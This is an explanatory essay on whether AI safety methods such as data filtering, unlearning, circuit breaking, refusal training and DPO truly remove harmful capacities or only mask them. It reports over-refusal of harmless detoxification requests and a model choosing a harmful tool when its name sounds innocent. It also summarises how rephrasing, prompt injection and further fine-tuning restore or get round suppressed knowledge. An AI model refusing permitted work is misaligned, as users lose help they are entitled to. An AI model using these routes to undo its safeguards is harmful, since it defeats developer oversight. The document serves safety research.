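# Whether suppressing a model's capacities prevents harm or only removes its ability to recognise it

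## What safety training can take away from a model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text, some of it dangerous or hateful. Developers make the models safer partly by removing things such as knowledge about pathogens, the ability to write a convincing threat, or the habit of saying certain things. This can destroy a model's ability to do harm, hide that ability while leaving it intact, or damage the model's ability to recognise harm. Researchers disagree about which of these happens, and when.

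Suppose a developer has trained a model until it no longer writes hate speech, and a forum then wants to use it as a moderator. The model would have to read hate speech, label it, explain which rule it breaks, and sometimes rewrite a post to remove the abuse but keep the point. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested the rewriting. Nine models, most of them small and by now old, were given a bare instruction to detoxify a text while preserving its meaning. Although the request is harmless, the models refused between roughly 3% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the collection of posts (an answer that did the job but added a sermon also counted as a refusal). Researchers use the term over-refusal for declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. When the English posts were translated into Chinese,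 detoxified there by the model, and translated back, the refusal rate fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. This suggests that the model probably had the skill all along but refused to use it.

Labelling has the same problem. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025), researchers used an OpenAI model to detect hate speech, and 144 times it returned a content-policy refusal instead of a label. They recorded all of these as "hateful", assuming that hateful content had triggered the refusal. That may often be right, but a forum cannot tell from a refusal whether the model understood the post. Moderation also relies on a model's knowledge. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025), a model serving as a personal content filter blocked toxic text by default, using knowledge it already had. Some safety methods aim to erase this kind of knowledge.

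### Where each intervention acts

A language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. During pretraining, the developer feeds in billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network predicts the text wrongly. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but little training in how to respond to people. In post-training, the developer adjusts the same weights using far less material, either by showing the model good answers to copy or by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which helps explain why developers would rather repair a finished model than start again.

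**Data filtering** comes before all this. The developer deletes text on a subject so that the model never reads it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, checked every document against a list of terms from the literature on biological threats, and a small classifier decided whether to remove those with two or more matches. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the list flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed single tokens (words or pieces of words), because a harmless page can contain a few informative phrases. They cite GPT-2, a 2019 model that learned basic French from stray French phrases in English documents.

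Filtering gives the model no signal about how to behave when the missing subject comes up, as *DETER* (2026) points out. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) also see signs that filtering works better against complex abilities, such as helping with weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. The forum moderator is therefore one of the harder cases for filtering.

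**Unlearning** trains a finished model further to erase chosen knowledge. The developer needs two sets of text, one for the subject the model should lose (the forget domain) and one for the subjects it should keep (the retain domain). A standard method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, pushes the network's internal representation of forget-domain text towards a random direction and holds its representation of everything else steady. The developer has only a sample of the unwanted behaviour but wants to remove all of it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) cites evidence that the erasure can spread to kinds of harm that were not in the sample, perhaps because harmful answers of different kinds have much in common. Developers would usually welcome that spread, but it also means that nobody knows in advance exactly where the erasure stops.

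**Editing weights or activations** is more direct. Activations are the temporary values a model computes as it reads a piece of text. Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues used for comparison, uses small add-on modules to turn the activations for harmful text at right angles to their original direction, while leaving those for harmless text unchanged. Other researchers have tried to delete whole concepts, such as "violence" or "abuse", from a model's representations. If that succeeded completely, the model could probably no longer flag abuse. Developers can also steer activations while the model is in use, without changing its weights. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this to keep a model's refusals but steer them towards explanation and safer alternatives.

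**Refusal training** teaches a model to decline requests but leaves its knowledge in place. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that whether a model refuses can depend on wording. They asked o3, an OpenAI model with this training, for technical details on igniting a firework composition from a distance. It fully answered a neutrally phrased question but refused a blunter request for the same information.

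**Penalties on what the model writes** depend on the answer, not the request. In Yuan and colleagues' method, one grader scores an answer for safety and another for helpfulness, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A severe violation gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. The model therefore does best by giving the most helpful answer that stays within the rules, and it gets no reward for forgetting what it knows.

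### Capacity, tendency and recognition

These methods have different targets, which need separate names. *Capacity* is what a model can do if someone makes it try. *Tendency*, often called "propensity" in papers, is what it is inclined to do when nothing forces it. *Recognition* is the ability to tell that a request, text or situation is harmful, and to say why.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) separated capacity from tendency by experiment. Models were given a task and two simulated tools that could both complete it, one safe and one harmful, and the safe tool was then made to fail. Since either tool could do the job, the choice showed inclination rather than skill. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tool 15.8% of the time when the tool's name revealed the danger and 59.3% of the time when the name sounded innocent, although the tool's description explicitly warned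 of the consequences in both cases. The model had the information it needed to recognise the harm, but much of its caution seems to have depended on the name. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise treats measuring capacity and measuring tendency as separate jobs. Testers have to bring out what a system can do, and then find out how likely it is to do it.

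To recognise harm, a moderator has to judge two things correctly, which Im and colleagues define as separate functions: whether a text is toxic and whether the instruction is acceptable. A model that judges only toxicity will refuse to clean up a hateful post, while one that judges only the instruction may help someone polish an insult because the request is polite. *Discrimination*, in the sense of telling harmful cases from harmless ones that resemble them, depends on judging the text and the instruction separately.

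Three outcomes are then possible when a developer suppresses something.

*Removal* means that the capacity is gone and the model would have to learn it again. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) states a caveat to this definition mathematically. After complete filtering, the mutual information between the deleted data and the trained weights is zero, so the weights contain no information about that particular sample. But harmless data can still support the harmful task, since a model that has never read about poisons may know a good deal of chemistry.

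*Masking* means the capacity remains in the model but no longer shows in ordinary use. The translation trick with the hateful posts looks like a mild case, although the hidden skill was useful.

*Lost recognition* means that the model can no longer notice the harm, whether or not it can still cause it. This loss can therefore occur with either of the others, and it can be partial. Rathi and Radford filtered medical text out of pretraining and then fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The filtered models were almost as good as unfiltered ones at separating medical from non-medical tokens, but they struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease. The researchers think this is probably because a filtered model can tell material it has trained on from material it has not, which is enough for refusing a whole subject but too coarse for judgements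 within it.

### Why one score can fit all three

Most safety tests count harmful answers. A tester sends harmful requests and a grader, usually another language model, marks the replies. One common rubric comes from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). The grader notes whether the model refused and rates the reply from 1 to 5 for how convincing it is and again for how specific it is. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the scoring rule, with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

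score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

Researchers still use it; *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) applies the same rule in an equivalent form.

A model that has the relevant knowledge but refuses scores 0, and so does one that lacks it and answers with nonsense, because its two ratings fall to the bottom of their scales. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reproduces the rubric, under which the grader must also count a reply as a refusal if it contains no specific information that would help. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models answered a medical question by saying that bone cysts are a type of bacteria, which would count as a refusal under this rubric. A model that has lost the ability to recognise harm can also score 0 if it lacks the knowledge to answer or declines whenever it meets certain words, because the test doesn't involve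 judging a text.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity.

### A simple model of the harm

A little arithmetic shows what the single score hides. The model below is an illustration and all its numbers are invented. It has one term for harm that the model helps to cause and another for harm that it fails to catch:

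harm per harmful request = (1 − *r*) × *q* × *L*

harm per case the model was meant to catch = (1 − *d*) × *M*

Here *r* is the chance that the model refuses, *q* is the quality of its help if it does not refuse (from 0 for useless to 1 for complete), and *L* is the loss that complete help would cause. In the other term, *d* is the chance that the model detects a dangerous item, and *M* is the loss if it misses one. Refusal training raises *r*, and removing a capacity lowers *q*. Losing the ability to recognise danger lowers *d*, which a count of harmful answers does not measure.

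| Situation | Values | Result per 100 requests or items |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge intact, refusal holds | *r* = 0.9, *q* = 0.8 | 8 units of effective help |
| Knowledge intact, refusal fails | *r* = 0, *q* = 0.8 | 80 units of effective help |
| Knowledge cut, no refusal | *r* = 0, *q* = 0.1 | 10 units of effective help |
| Recognition intact | *d* = 0.9 | 10 misses |
| Recognition damaged | *d* = 0.6 | 40 misses |

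On an ordinary test, the refusing model gives slightly less help with harmful requests than the ignorant one, 8 units against 10. If an attacker can switch the refusal off, it gives 80 units, eight times as much as the ignorant model. If a share *f* of harmful requests comes from people who can defeat the refusal, the refusing model gives 8 + 72*f* units, which is more than the ignorant model gives once *f* passes 1 in 36, or about 3%. Because that threshold is low, the case for removing the knowledge looks strong on these numbers.

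The other term can reverse this result. Suppose that cutting the knowledge also lowers *d* from 0.9 to 0.6, so that the model misses 30 more dangerous items per hundred. If every refusal would have failed, the cut prevents 70 units of help and is worth making as long as a miss does less than about 2.3 times as much harm as a complete answer (70/30). If only a quarter of the requests come from people who can defeat the refusal (*f* = 0.25), the refusing model gives 26 units of help and the cut prevents only 16 of them. The cut is then worth making only if a miss does at most about half as much harm as a complete answer.

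All of this assumes equal numbers of harmful requests and items to catch, which will rarely be true. A public chatbot gets many harmful requests, while a moderation service gets mostly items to catch. Yu and colleagues make a related correction when they multiply the rate of non-refusal by how often each kind of request occurs in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, has similar refusal rates for self-harm (97.8%) and hate (95.1%), but after the correction the exposure is about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. The two-term model also leaves out the harm from over-refusal, and it depends on measuring *d* correctly. If every refusal to judge a post counts as a detection, as it did in the GPT-4o mini experiment, a model that has stopped judging posts can appear to be good at detecting harmful ones.

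There are three views of what suppression does to these quantities. O'Brien and colleagues argue for keeping dangerous material out of training, because an attacker can bring little out of a model that never learned it, so *q* stays low even under pressure. Jain and colleagues, in a 2023 paper quoted at the start of *Deep Ignorance*, hold that further training mostly puts a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain unchanged, so *q* can be restored with little effort. The third view is a worry that Rathi and Radford set out before testing it, that a model must know harm to respond to it properly, so lowering *q* also lowers *d*. Studies suggest this too, since models that had read less toxic text wrote less of it but were harder to align on toxic queries.

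## The case that removing a capacity prevents the harm

A model trained to refuse still contains the information it withholds, so the refusal has to hold against every attack. In November 2025 Bengio and colleagues reported that attackers using prompt injection (inputs written to get past a model's safeguards) still succeeded about half the time when given ten tries. Developers have less control over open-weight models, which anyone can download. They cannot recall the copies or see how people use them, and people have already trained many downloaded models further to disable their safeguards or perform harmful tasks. O'Brien and colleagues therefore think that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible, at best, only where people can reach the model solely through an interface that the developer monitors.

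Their alternative is to keep the knowledge out from the start. In a collection of short online posts, O'Brien (2026) gives the example of bomb-making. A model without the necessary knowledge would probably be of little use to a bomber, even if it never refused a request.

### The inability argument

Developers of advanced models have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. A safety case can rest on the claim that the developer controls what the system does, that its safeguards will hold, or that the model is unable to contribute to a particular harm. The argument from inability is that the harm requires a capacity the model lacks, however hard anyone tries to bring it out, so the model cannot contribute to the harm, whatever its tendencies and whoever is using it. A developer who can show this does not have to foresee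 every attack or guess what users intend.

The difficult step is showing that the model lacks the capacity. A low test score is not enough, because a model that refuses to answer can also score low. Like several earlier papers, O'Brien and colleagues test for the capacity by tampering with the model. If testers alter its weights and activations in many different ways and still cannot get the ability out, that is strong evidence that the model has no internal machinery for it. It is never quite proof, because another attack might succeed, and O'Brien and colleagues describe their own results as a lower bound on what a better attack might extract.

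The argument also applies to some extent to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Filters on what users type stop many attacks but probably not all, and an attacker who gets past them gets less help from a model that lacks the relevant knowledge.

### Models that never read the material

To test this, O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general text, and for the last 50 billion the researchers raised the share of instructional and specialised material. They trained one model on all the data and the others on filtered versions.

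The filter was the keyword blocklist and classifier described earlier. The team used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to compile the blocklist from 24,453 documents on subjects close to biological threats. They trained the classifier on 198,184 examples to distinguish threat-related biology from ordinary biology and from everything else. The keyword search needed little computation and sorted most of the documents, so the classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

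The strictest filter used only the blocklist and removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. A milder filter worked the same way in the main phase, but in the final phase it used the classifier to keep some of the documents the blocklist had flagged, which lowered removals to 4.96%. The filtered models were trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Any gap in their knowledge would then come from the missing subject matter rather than from less training.

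The researchers used WMDP-Bio as a proxy for whether the models could help with a weapon, which they did not test. Experts wrote its multiple-choice questions to cover knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself but closely related to dangerous work. Guessing among the four options should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so the team made two stricter versions. For one, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the other, which has 1,076 questions, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

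The filtered models scored at about chance on the second version. They did clearly worse than the unfiltered model on the first version, but still answered more questions correctly than models treated with circuit breaking. The filters had at most minor effects on general ability, which the team measured with tests of common sense, reading comprehension, 53 non-biology subjects, and high-school and college biology.

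The team deliberately kept these models weak. It stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the public version of WMDP-Bio, and none of the models had the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can keep a body of facts out of a small model with little downside, but it is much weaker evidence about skills that draw on many subjects.

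### Training the knowledge back in

The main competing method in these experiments was circuit breaking, described earlier, which turns a finished model's activations for harmful text away from their original direction. This is meant to disrupt the signal that later layers receive, so that the model cannot use its knowledge. The researchers applied circuit breaking at several depths in the network. They also tried a variant that attacks the activations during training so that the model learns to resist such attacks, and it performed about as well overall.

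Circuit breaking and filtering performed roughly equally on ordinary questions, but their results differed when the researchers tampered with the models. In the main attack, the team trained each model further on two passes through the 24,453 threat-related documents, which took 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of the missing material but remained well below the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Filtering did less well against another attack, which altered activations directly, but only on the multiple-choice version of the test. The team suspects that this attack taught the models tricks for answering such questions.

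The researchers repeated the procedure with harmless text, replacing the biology corpus with Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores on the threat-related questions did not change, but circuit breaking quickly lost its effect. General encyclopedia text could hardly have taught a model this much specialised biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the circuit-broken models. By the definitions used here, circuit breaking had masked the capacity, while filtering came much closer to removing it. Companies routinely train downloaded models on their own documents, so a company could undo circuit breaking without meaning to or noticing.

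It is less clear how much protection 300 million tokens gives. O'Brien and colleagues say this is not a large amount in absolute terms, and anyone equipped to run a hundred steps of training could run thousands more for little extra money. They think good training material would be the scarcer resource. Building the WMDP questions and document collections cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. But nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

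Researchers have tried to make filtered knowledge harder to restore. O'Brien and colleagues had a Claude model rewrite the biology corpus with false information and mixed the result into the final phase of training, expecting a misinformed model to be harder to teach than an ignorant one. They found no convincing benefit. Further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because it made them more familiar with biology in general. *DETER* reports better results from alternating training on filtered text with steps of gradient ascent, which adjust the weights so that the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text. To bring a one-billion-parameter model trained this way level with an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. The experiment targeted general medical knowledge, so it did not test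 whether the method works for knowledge about weapons.

### Supplying what the model lacks

Filtering removes facts from a model but leaves its ability to use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a Claude model write 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their own models on them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking did interfere with the use of supplied information, so the two methods complement each other. Models with both resisted a wider range of attacks than models with only one. But no defence they tested withstood further training combined with supplied text.

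In 2025 the team replied that anyone who can find the dangerous text and paste it into a prompt can also read it without help, so the model adds little. O'Brien has since abandoned this argument, calling it a mistake of the chatbot era. By autumn 2026 O'Brien, who knows how to code, was still getting enormous help from many Claude agents that ran experiments around the clock. Someone with the right documents may likewise gain a great deal from a model that can act on them. O'Brien now worries that the original paper was too optimistic, and concludes that filtering alone is not enough to make open weights safe.

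This is a serious concession, but part of the case still holds. The filtered models did fail to learn the material, and they still lagged on it after far more retraining than earlier safeguards had survived. O'Brien no longer claims that this makes the models safe in the hands of a determined attacker, for whom *q*, the quality of the help, depends on the model plus whatever the attacker can give it.

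### What developers have done

Several developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, said publicly in 2025 that they filtered their training data for harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues complained that none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much they had removed, or how they had checked the result. Bengio and colleagues point out that it is also hard to be sure of catching all the harmful content in datasets this large.

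*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic, reports an experiment in which a classifier removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before models were trained from scratch. Accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which the researchers describe as a cut of a third relative to the 25% expected from guessing. Scores on code, prose and general knowledge did not drop significantly. The result points in the same direction as O'Brien's, but the effect is small because the unfiltered model scored only about nine points above chance. The researchers did not yet examine how easily further training would restore the knowledge.

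Chen and colleagues' search for a good filter shows how hard it can be to specify what to remove. Of the six methods they tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet following written rules was the best at sorting practice documents, which versions of the same model had written. When they added it as a second check on real data, the filtered model's score on the harmful questions rose slightly. They suggest that real documents differ from the practice ones, and that harm may be too nuanced to capture in a short set of instructions. O'Brien also mentions negative results from OpenAI and finds them hard to reconcile with the positive ones.

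Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose, have relied more heavily on filtering. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants) out of their training data, and the makers of ESM3-open did the same with a large set of viral proteins. They did so before anyone had tested how well filtering resists tampering in biological models.

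The largest public comparison so far concerns hacking and comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as O'Brien's models. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on. The company traced this to security material in the later training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards good outputs. It removed both from training for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

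Moonshot then tested whether the model could write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws, allowing three attempts at each. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's figures for two other models, 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3 and 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, an open model from Moonshot's competitor DeepSeek.

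The AsiaOne headline *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) is accurate, but the curb was slight. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later ran the released model on three new cyber ranges, simulated networks on which testers measure hacking ability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Kimi model was the first open-weight model to match a closed Anthropic model from June. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid advancing the overall frontier of hacking ability with open weights, and it says the model remains behind closed ones that have been public for at least three months.

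None of this refutes O'Brien's experiment, because Moonshot ran a different one. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so Moonshot filtered late, when the underlying model had probably already been trained on a good deal of text about security. There is still no public test of filtering from the start of training at close to this size.

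### Could a strong model work it out anyway?

When O'Brien first announced the filtering results, readers objected that a model that knows physics and chemistry might derive what the filter removed, particularly if someone described the goal in neutral terms. News reports, novels and textbooks in the training data also contain fragments of dangerous subjects, which a capable model could put together. On this view, the only sure protection is to remove the surrounding science too or to weaken the model's reasoning, and either would spoil the model for ordinary work. One reader added that if a model can be kept ignorant so easily, it cannot be very smart.

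Some knowledge is harder to reconstruct than this suggests. Reasoning can narrow down what happened in a particular laboratory experiment, but often cannot settle it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts like these, which come from a small share of documents. Rathi and Radford found that filtering hurt performance on the missing subject more as model size increased, up to 1.8 billion parameters, which is some evidence against the idea that larger models are better at filling the gap.

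Models that small cannot work out much by reasoning, though, so the trend may not continue. The reader who pressed the objection hardest in 2025 conceded that language models were poor at this sort of invention and might always be. The assumption that they will stay poor at it is weak in late 2026, and O'Brien now expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve.

Moonshot's results suggest that filtering training data may already be failing to prevent hacking ability. The score on the exploit test rose by almost 48 points from Kimi K3 to the released K3.1 Pro, although Moonshot had removed the security data from the new training. Leaving that data in raised the score by only another 9.5 points. Some of the larger gain may come from security material that the filter missed or that K3 had already read, but much of it probably comes from better general programming,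 which a company selling a coding model cannot filter out. The objection that models can reconstruct a removed capacity therefore looks strong for skills that develop from useful ones, and weaker, at least for now, for specialised facts.

### What defenders lose

People who defend against a threat often need the same knowledge as people who pose it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of coding, where the ability that makes a model valuable to programmers can also help someone attack a computer system. In biology and chemistry, Chen and colleagues found that the damage from an overly aggressive filter fell mainly on harmless questions in those sciences. Moonshot makes a similar argument for open release, saying its model could help teams check old software that rarely gets a security review.

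Supporters of filtering suggest ways to give trusted users the missing knowledge. A filtered model can still use information supplied as text, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a closed model could connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge only for those users. A developer could also make two models, training the missing material back into one for approved users. Rathi and Radford argue that this would be fairly cheap for the developer but expensive for an outsider. Supporters also argue that many uses may not need the knowledge. O'Brien quotes Sarah Edwards, a British member of parliament, who asked in October 2026 why models for specific public-sector tasks had to learn from everything in the world.

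It may also be possible to separate defence from attack. In a discussion under O'Brien's posts, one participant argued that models can spot and repair a flaw more easily than they can build a working exploit, which takes many correct steps with little feedback along the way. If so, a filter might hinder attackers more than defenders. O'Brien has wanted to test whether a developer can remove offensive security knowledge without harming ordinary software engineering. Moonshot's experiment removed little of the offensive skill, so it does not show whether this is possible.

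The database and the second model both require the developer to control access. They suit closed models, where the developer can also monitor users and block requests, but not open-weight models, where the argument for removal is strongest. A small software team that runs an open model on its own machines to keep its code private would get only the filtered version.

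## The case that suppression only hides the capacity

When O'Brien and colleagues trained their circuit-broken models on Wikipedia articles, the models regained knowledge about biological threats that the articles could hardly have taught them. Some researchers think something similar happens whenever a developer tries to remove an ability from a finished model. They think pretraining builds the abilities, and the much smaller amount of later training mostly adds a thin layer that controls which ones show. This layer may work well until someone disturbs it, but the abilities stay intact underneath.

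### The wrapper

The idea got its name from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The researchers thought it could delete an unwanted ability, strengthen another that takes its place, or leave the ability alone and slightly adjust its output. To tell these outcomes apart, they needed models whose abilities they knew exactly, so they built small ones that did simple tasks such as counting letters.

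In the main experiment, a model learned during pretraining to count letters in a string. In some versions, the letter was almost always *a*. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count the letter *b*. Much of the new training data had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could take a shortcut by counting the *a*'s as before and adding one. A model that does this still counts the *a*'s, but it appears to have lost the skill because it changes the result before answering and so gives wrong answers when asked to count *a*'s. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper.

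Deleting 5 to 15 of a model's neurons (its simple units) brought back the old skill and damaged the new one, so those neurons were probably the wrapper. A linear probe could still read the number of *a*'s from the activations. When the team retrained such a model on its original task, it counted *a*'s perfectly after about 3,000 steps. A model that had never learned to count them took 4,500 steps and needed larger changes to its weights. The old skill came back much faster, in 100 to 1,000 steps, if the model had also practised a lot with *b* during pretraining.

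The researchers then ran a test closer to ordinary language. They took small models that wrote simple children's stories and fine-tuned them to stop using plot twists. One of these models still put a twist in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model that had never been trained on stories with twists. The researchers then trained both models on stories with twists. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model used them in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%, although the control had caught up by 3,000 steps. The figures are noisy (another model jumped to 88% and then fell back to 50%), but all the fine-tuned models relearned faster than the control. Probes could also still detect twists in their activations, which suggests that the models still recognised twists after they had mostly stopped writing them.

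These were toy models, and the counting task had a built-in shortcut that made a wrapper the easy solution. The result also depends on adjusting the weights in small steps. Jain and colleagues used steps 10 or 100 times smaller than those in pretraining, and the larger steps changed more of the capacities beneath the wrapper. But developers usually fine-tune with small steps too, because larger ones can damage abilities they want to keep. The researchers therefore warned that someone could accidentally remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning a model for an unrelated task.

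### How preference training steers around toxic text

Safety training on a real language model may work differently from a counting exercise. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method, by using it to reduce toxic writing in GPT2-medium, a model with 355 million parameters. Given two possible continuations of a text, DPO makes the preferred one more likely and the other less likely, while discouraging the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

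Lee and colleagues began by finding where the toxicity in GPT-2 came from. They trained a linear probe on online comments to tell toxic ones from harmless ones. It was 94% accurate and gave them a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to toxicity. Each neuron in the layers they studied responds to a certain pattern in the activations by adding a fixed vector to the running representation of the text, which makes some words more likely to come next. They picked out the 128 neurons whose vectors pointed most strongly in the toxic direction. Many of these neurons made swear words or insults more likely.

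The team then trained the model with DPO, and its average toxicity on prompts chosen to provoke abuse fell from 0.453 to 0.208, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the toxic vectors, like almost every other weight in the network, were practically unchanged. The training had made many tiny changes in earlier layers, which together moved the running representation away from the patterns that trigger the toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues describe this as a bypass. To test the explanation, they made seven of the toxic neurons easier to trigger, and toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO. The conference version of the paper also covers a larger model, Llama2-7b.

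This differs from Jain's wrapper, which was located in a few neurons. Lee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the difference comes from DPO's built-in penalty for drifting from the original model, which favours many small changes over a few large ones.

Later work showed that the bypass explained only part of DPO's effect. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, examined four models of up to 8 billion parameters. In each untreated model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to the activity levels those neurons had after DPO and changed nothing else. This reduced toxicity by only 2.5% to 24% as much as DPO did, depending on the model. The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons in the same layers. Roughly half of the neurons pushed the text away from toxicity and half pushed it towards toxicity, with a modest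 reduction overall.

The correction complicates the mechanism but does little to weaken the case for masking, since DPO still left the weights almost unchanged. Lee and colleagues had hoped that developers might one day eliminate the toxic regions instead of bypassing them. That looks harder if toxicity depends on so many neurons, because there may be no small region to remove.

### Neurons that learn to suppress

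DPO leaves abilities in place, perhaps unsurprisingly, since it was designed to change what a model prefers to write. Unlearning is supposed to erase abilities, but the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in the most comprehensive attempt to break unlearning methods, they proved about as fragile as ordinary safety training, because both mostly hide knowledge.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, offer an explanation. They took two models with 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, and used several common methods to make them forget facts about celebrities, such as which country a politician comes from. They then measured how each neuron influenced the probability of the correct answer:

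influence = *h* × ∂*P*/∂*h*

Here *h* is the neuron's activation and *P* is the probability that the model gives the correct answer. The second factor measures how much *P* changes when *h* changes a little. A neuron with positive influence raises *P*, and one with negative influence lowers it.

If unlearning erased a fact, the positive influence should shrink. It did shrink somewhat, but with most methods the negative influence grew more than the positive influence shrank. The training had apparently left much of the original knowledge in place and made other neurons cancel it out. The researchers call these other neurons spurious unlearning neurons.

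They also read the model's intermediate layers as if each were the final one, and compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a random wrong one. A model with no information about the answer would give the correct one the higher probability about half the time. After one standard method, some of the later layers did so only about 20% of the time. A network could hardly score so far below chance unless it still carried information about which answer is right.

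Yang and colleagues next retrained the Llama model on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested it on the others. They used only questions that the model had got wrong after unlearning, so its accuracy started at zero. After retraining, it rose to between 18% and 68%, depending on the unlearning method. Each question had three options, so a model that began guessing at random would score about 33%. Accuracy was well above that for four of the six methods, which is good evidence that the facts had survived. Retraining on 1,000 ordinary instructions gave weaker results. The Llama models never scored above a third, so they may have been guessing, although one of the Qwen models reached 64%.

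To fix this, the team penalized any growth in negative influence during unlearning. Training then had to weaken the neurons that support the answer instead of building up neurons that suppress it. With this change, the Llama model scored only 15% after the same retraining, and its intermediate layers showed no preference for or against the correct answer. The best existing method had scored 18%, so the improvement on the retraining test was small for that model.

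### Attempts to erase more deeply

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, looked for the surviving knowledge in particular layers of the network. They argue that unlearning turns some layers into "cover layers", which block knowledge still stored in others. Their method first unlearns in the usual way, then finds the groups of layers that still seem to hold most of the unwanted knowledge. It moves each group into a copy of the original model, freezes everything else and continues the unlearning there. Because the copy has no cover layers, the training has to change the group itself. The method then puts the retrained group back into the unlearned model.

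Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) argue in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that earlier methods missed the knowledge in a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer processes them. For example, the embedding for "Hogwarts" has much in common with the one for "wand". Their method finds the components that the embeddings of related tokens share and subtracts them, and it also makes edits deeper in the network. They tested it on 18 concepts, including Harry Potter and cannabis.

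Each of these teams compared its method with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the standard method described earlier. The table shows how accurately Llama models answered multiple-choice questions about the forgotten material.

| Source and method | Original model | After unlearning | After retraining | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Kim and colleagues: RMU | 92% | 0% | 53% | 33% |
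| Yang, Kim and colleagues: new method | 92% | 0% | 15% | 33% |
| Guo and colleagues: RMU | 66% | 30% | 65% | 25% |
| Guo and colleagues: new method | 66% | 29% | 39% | 25% |
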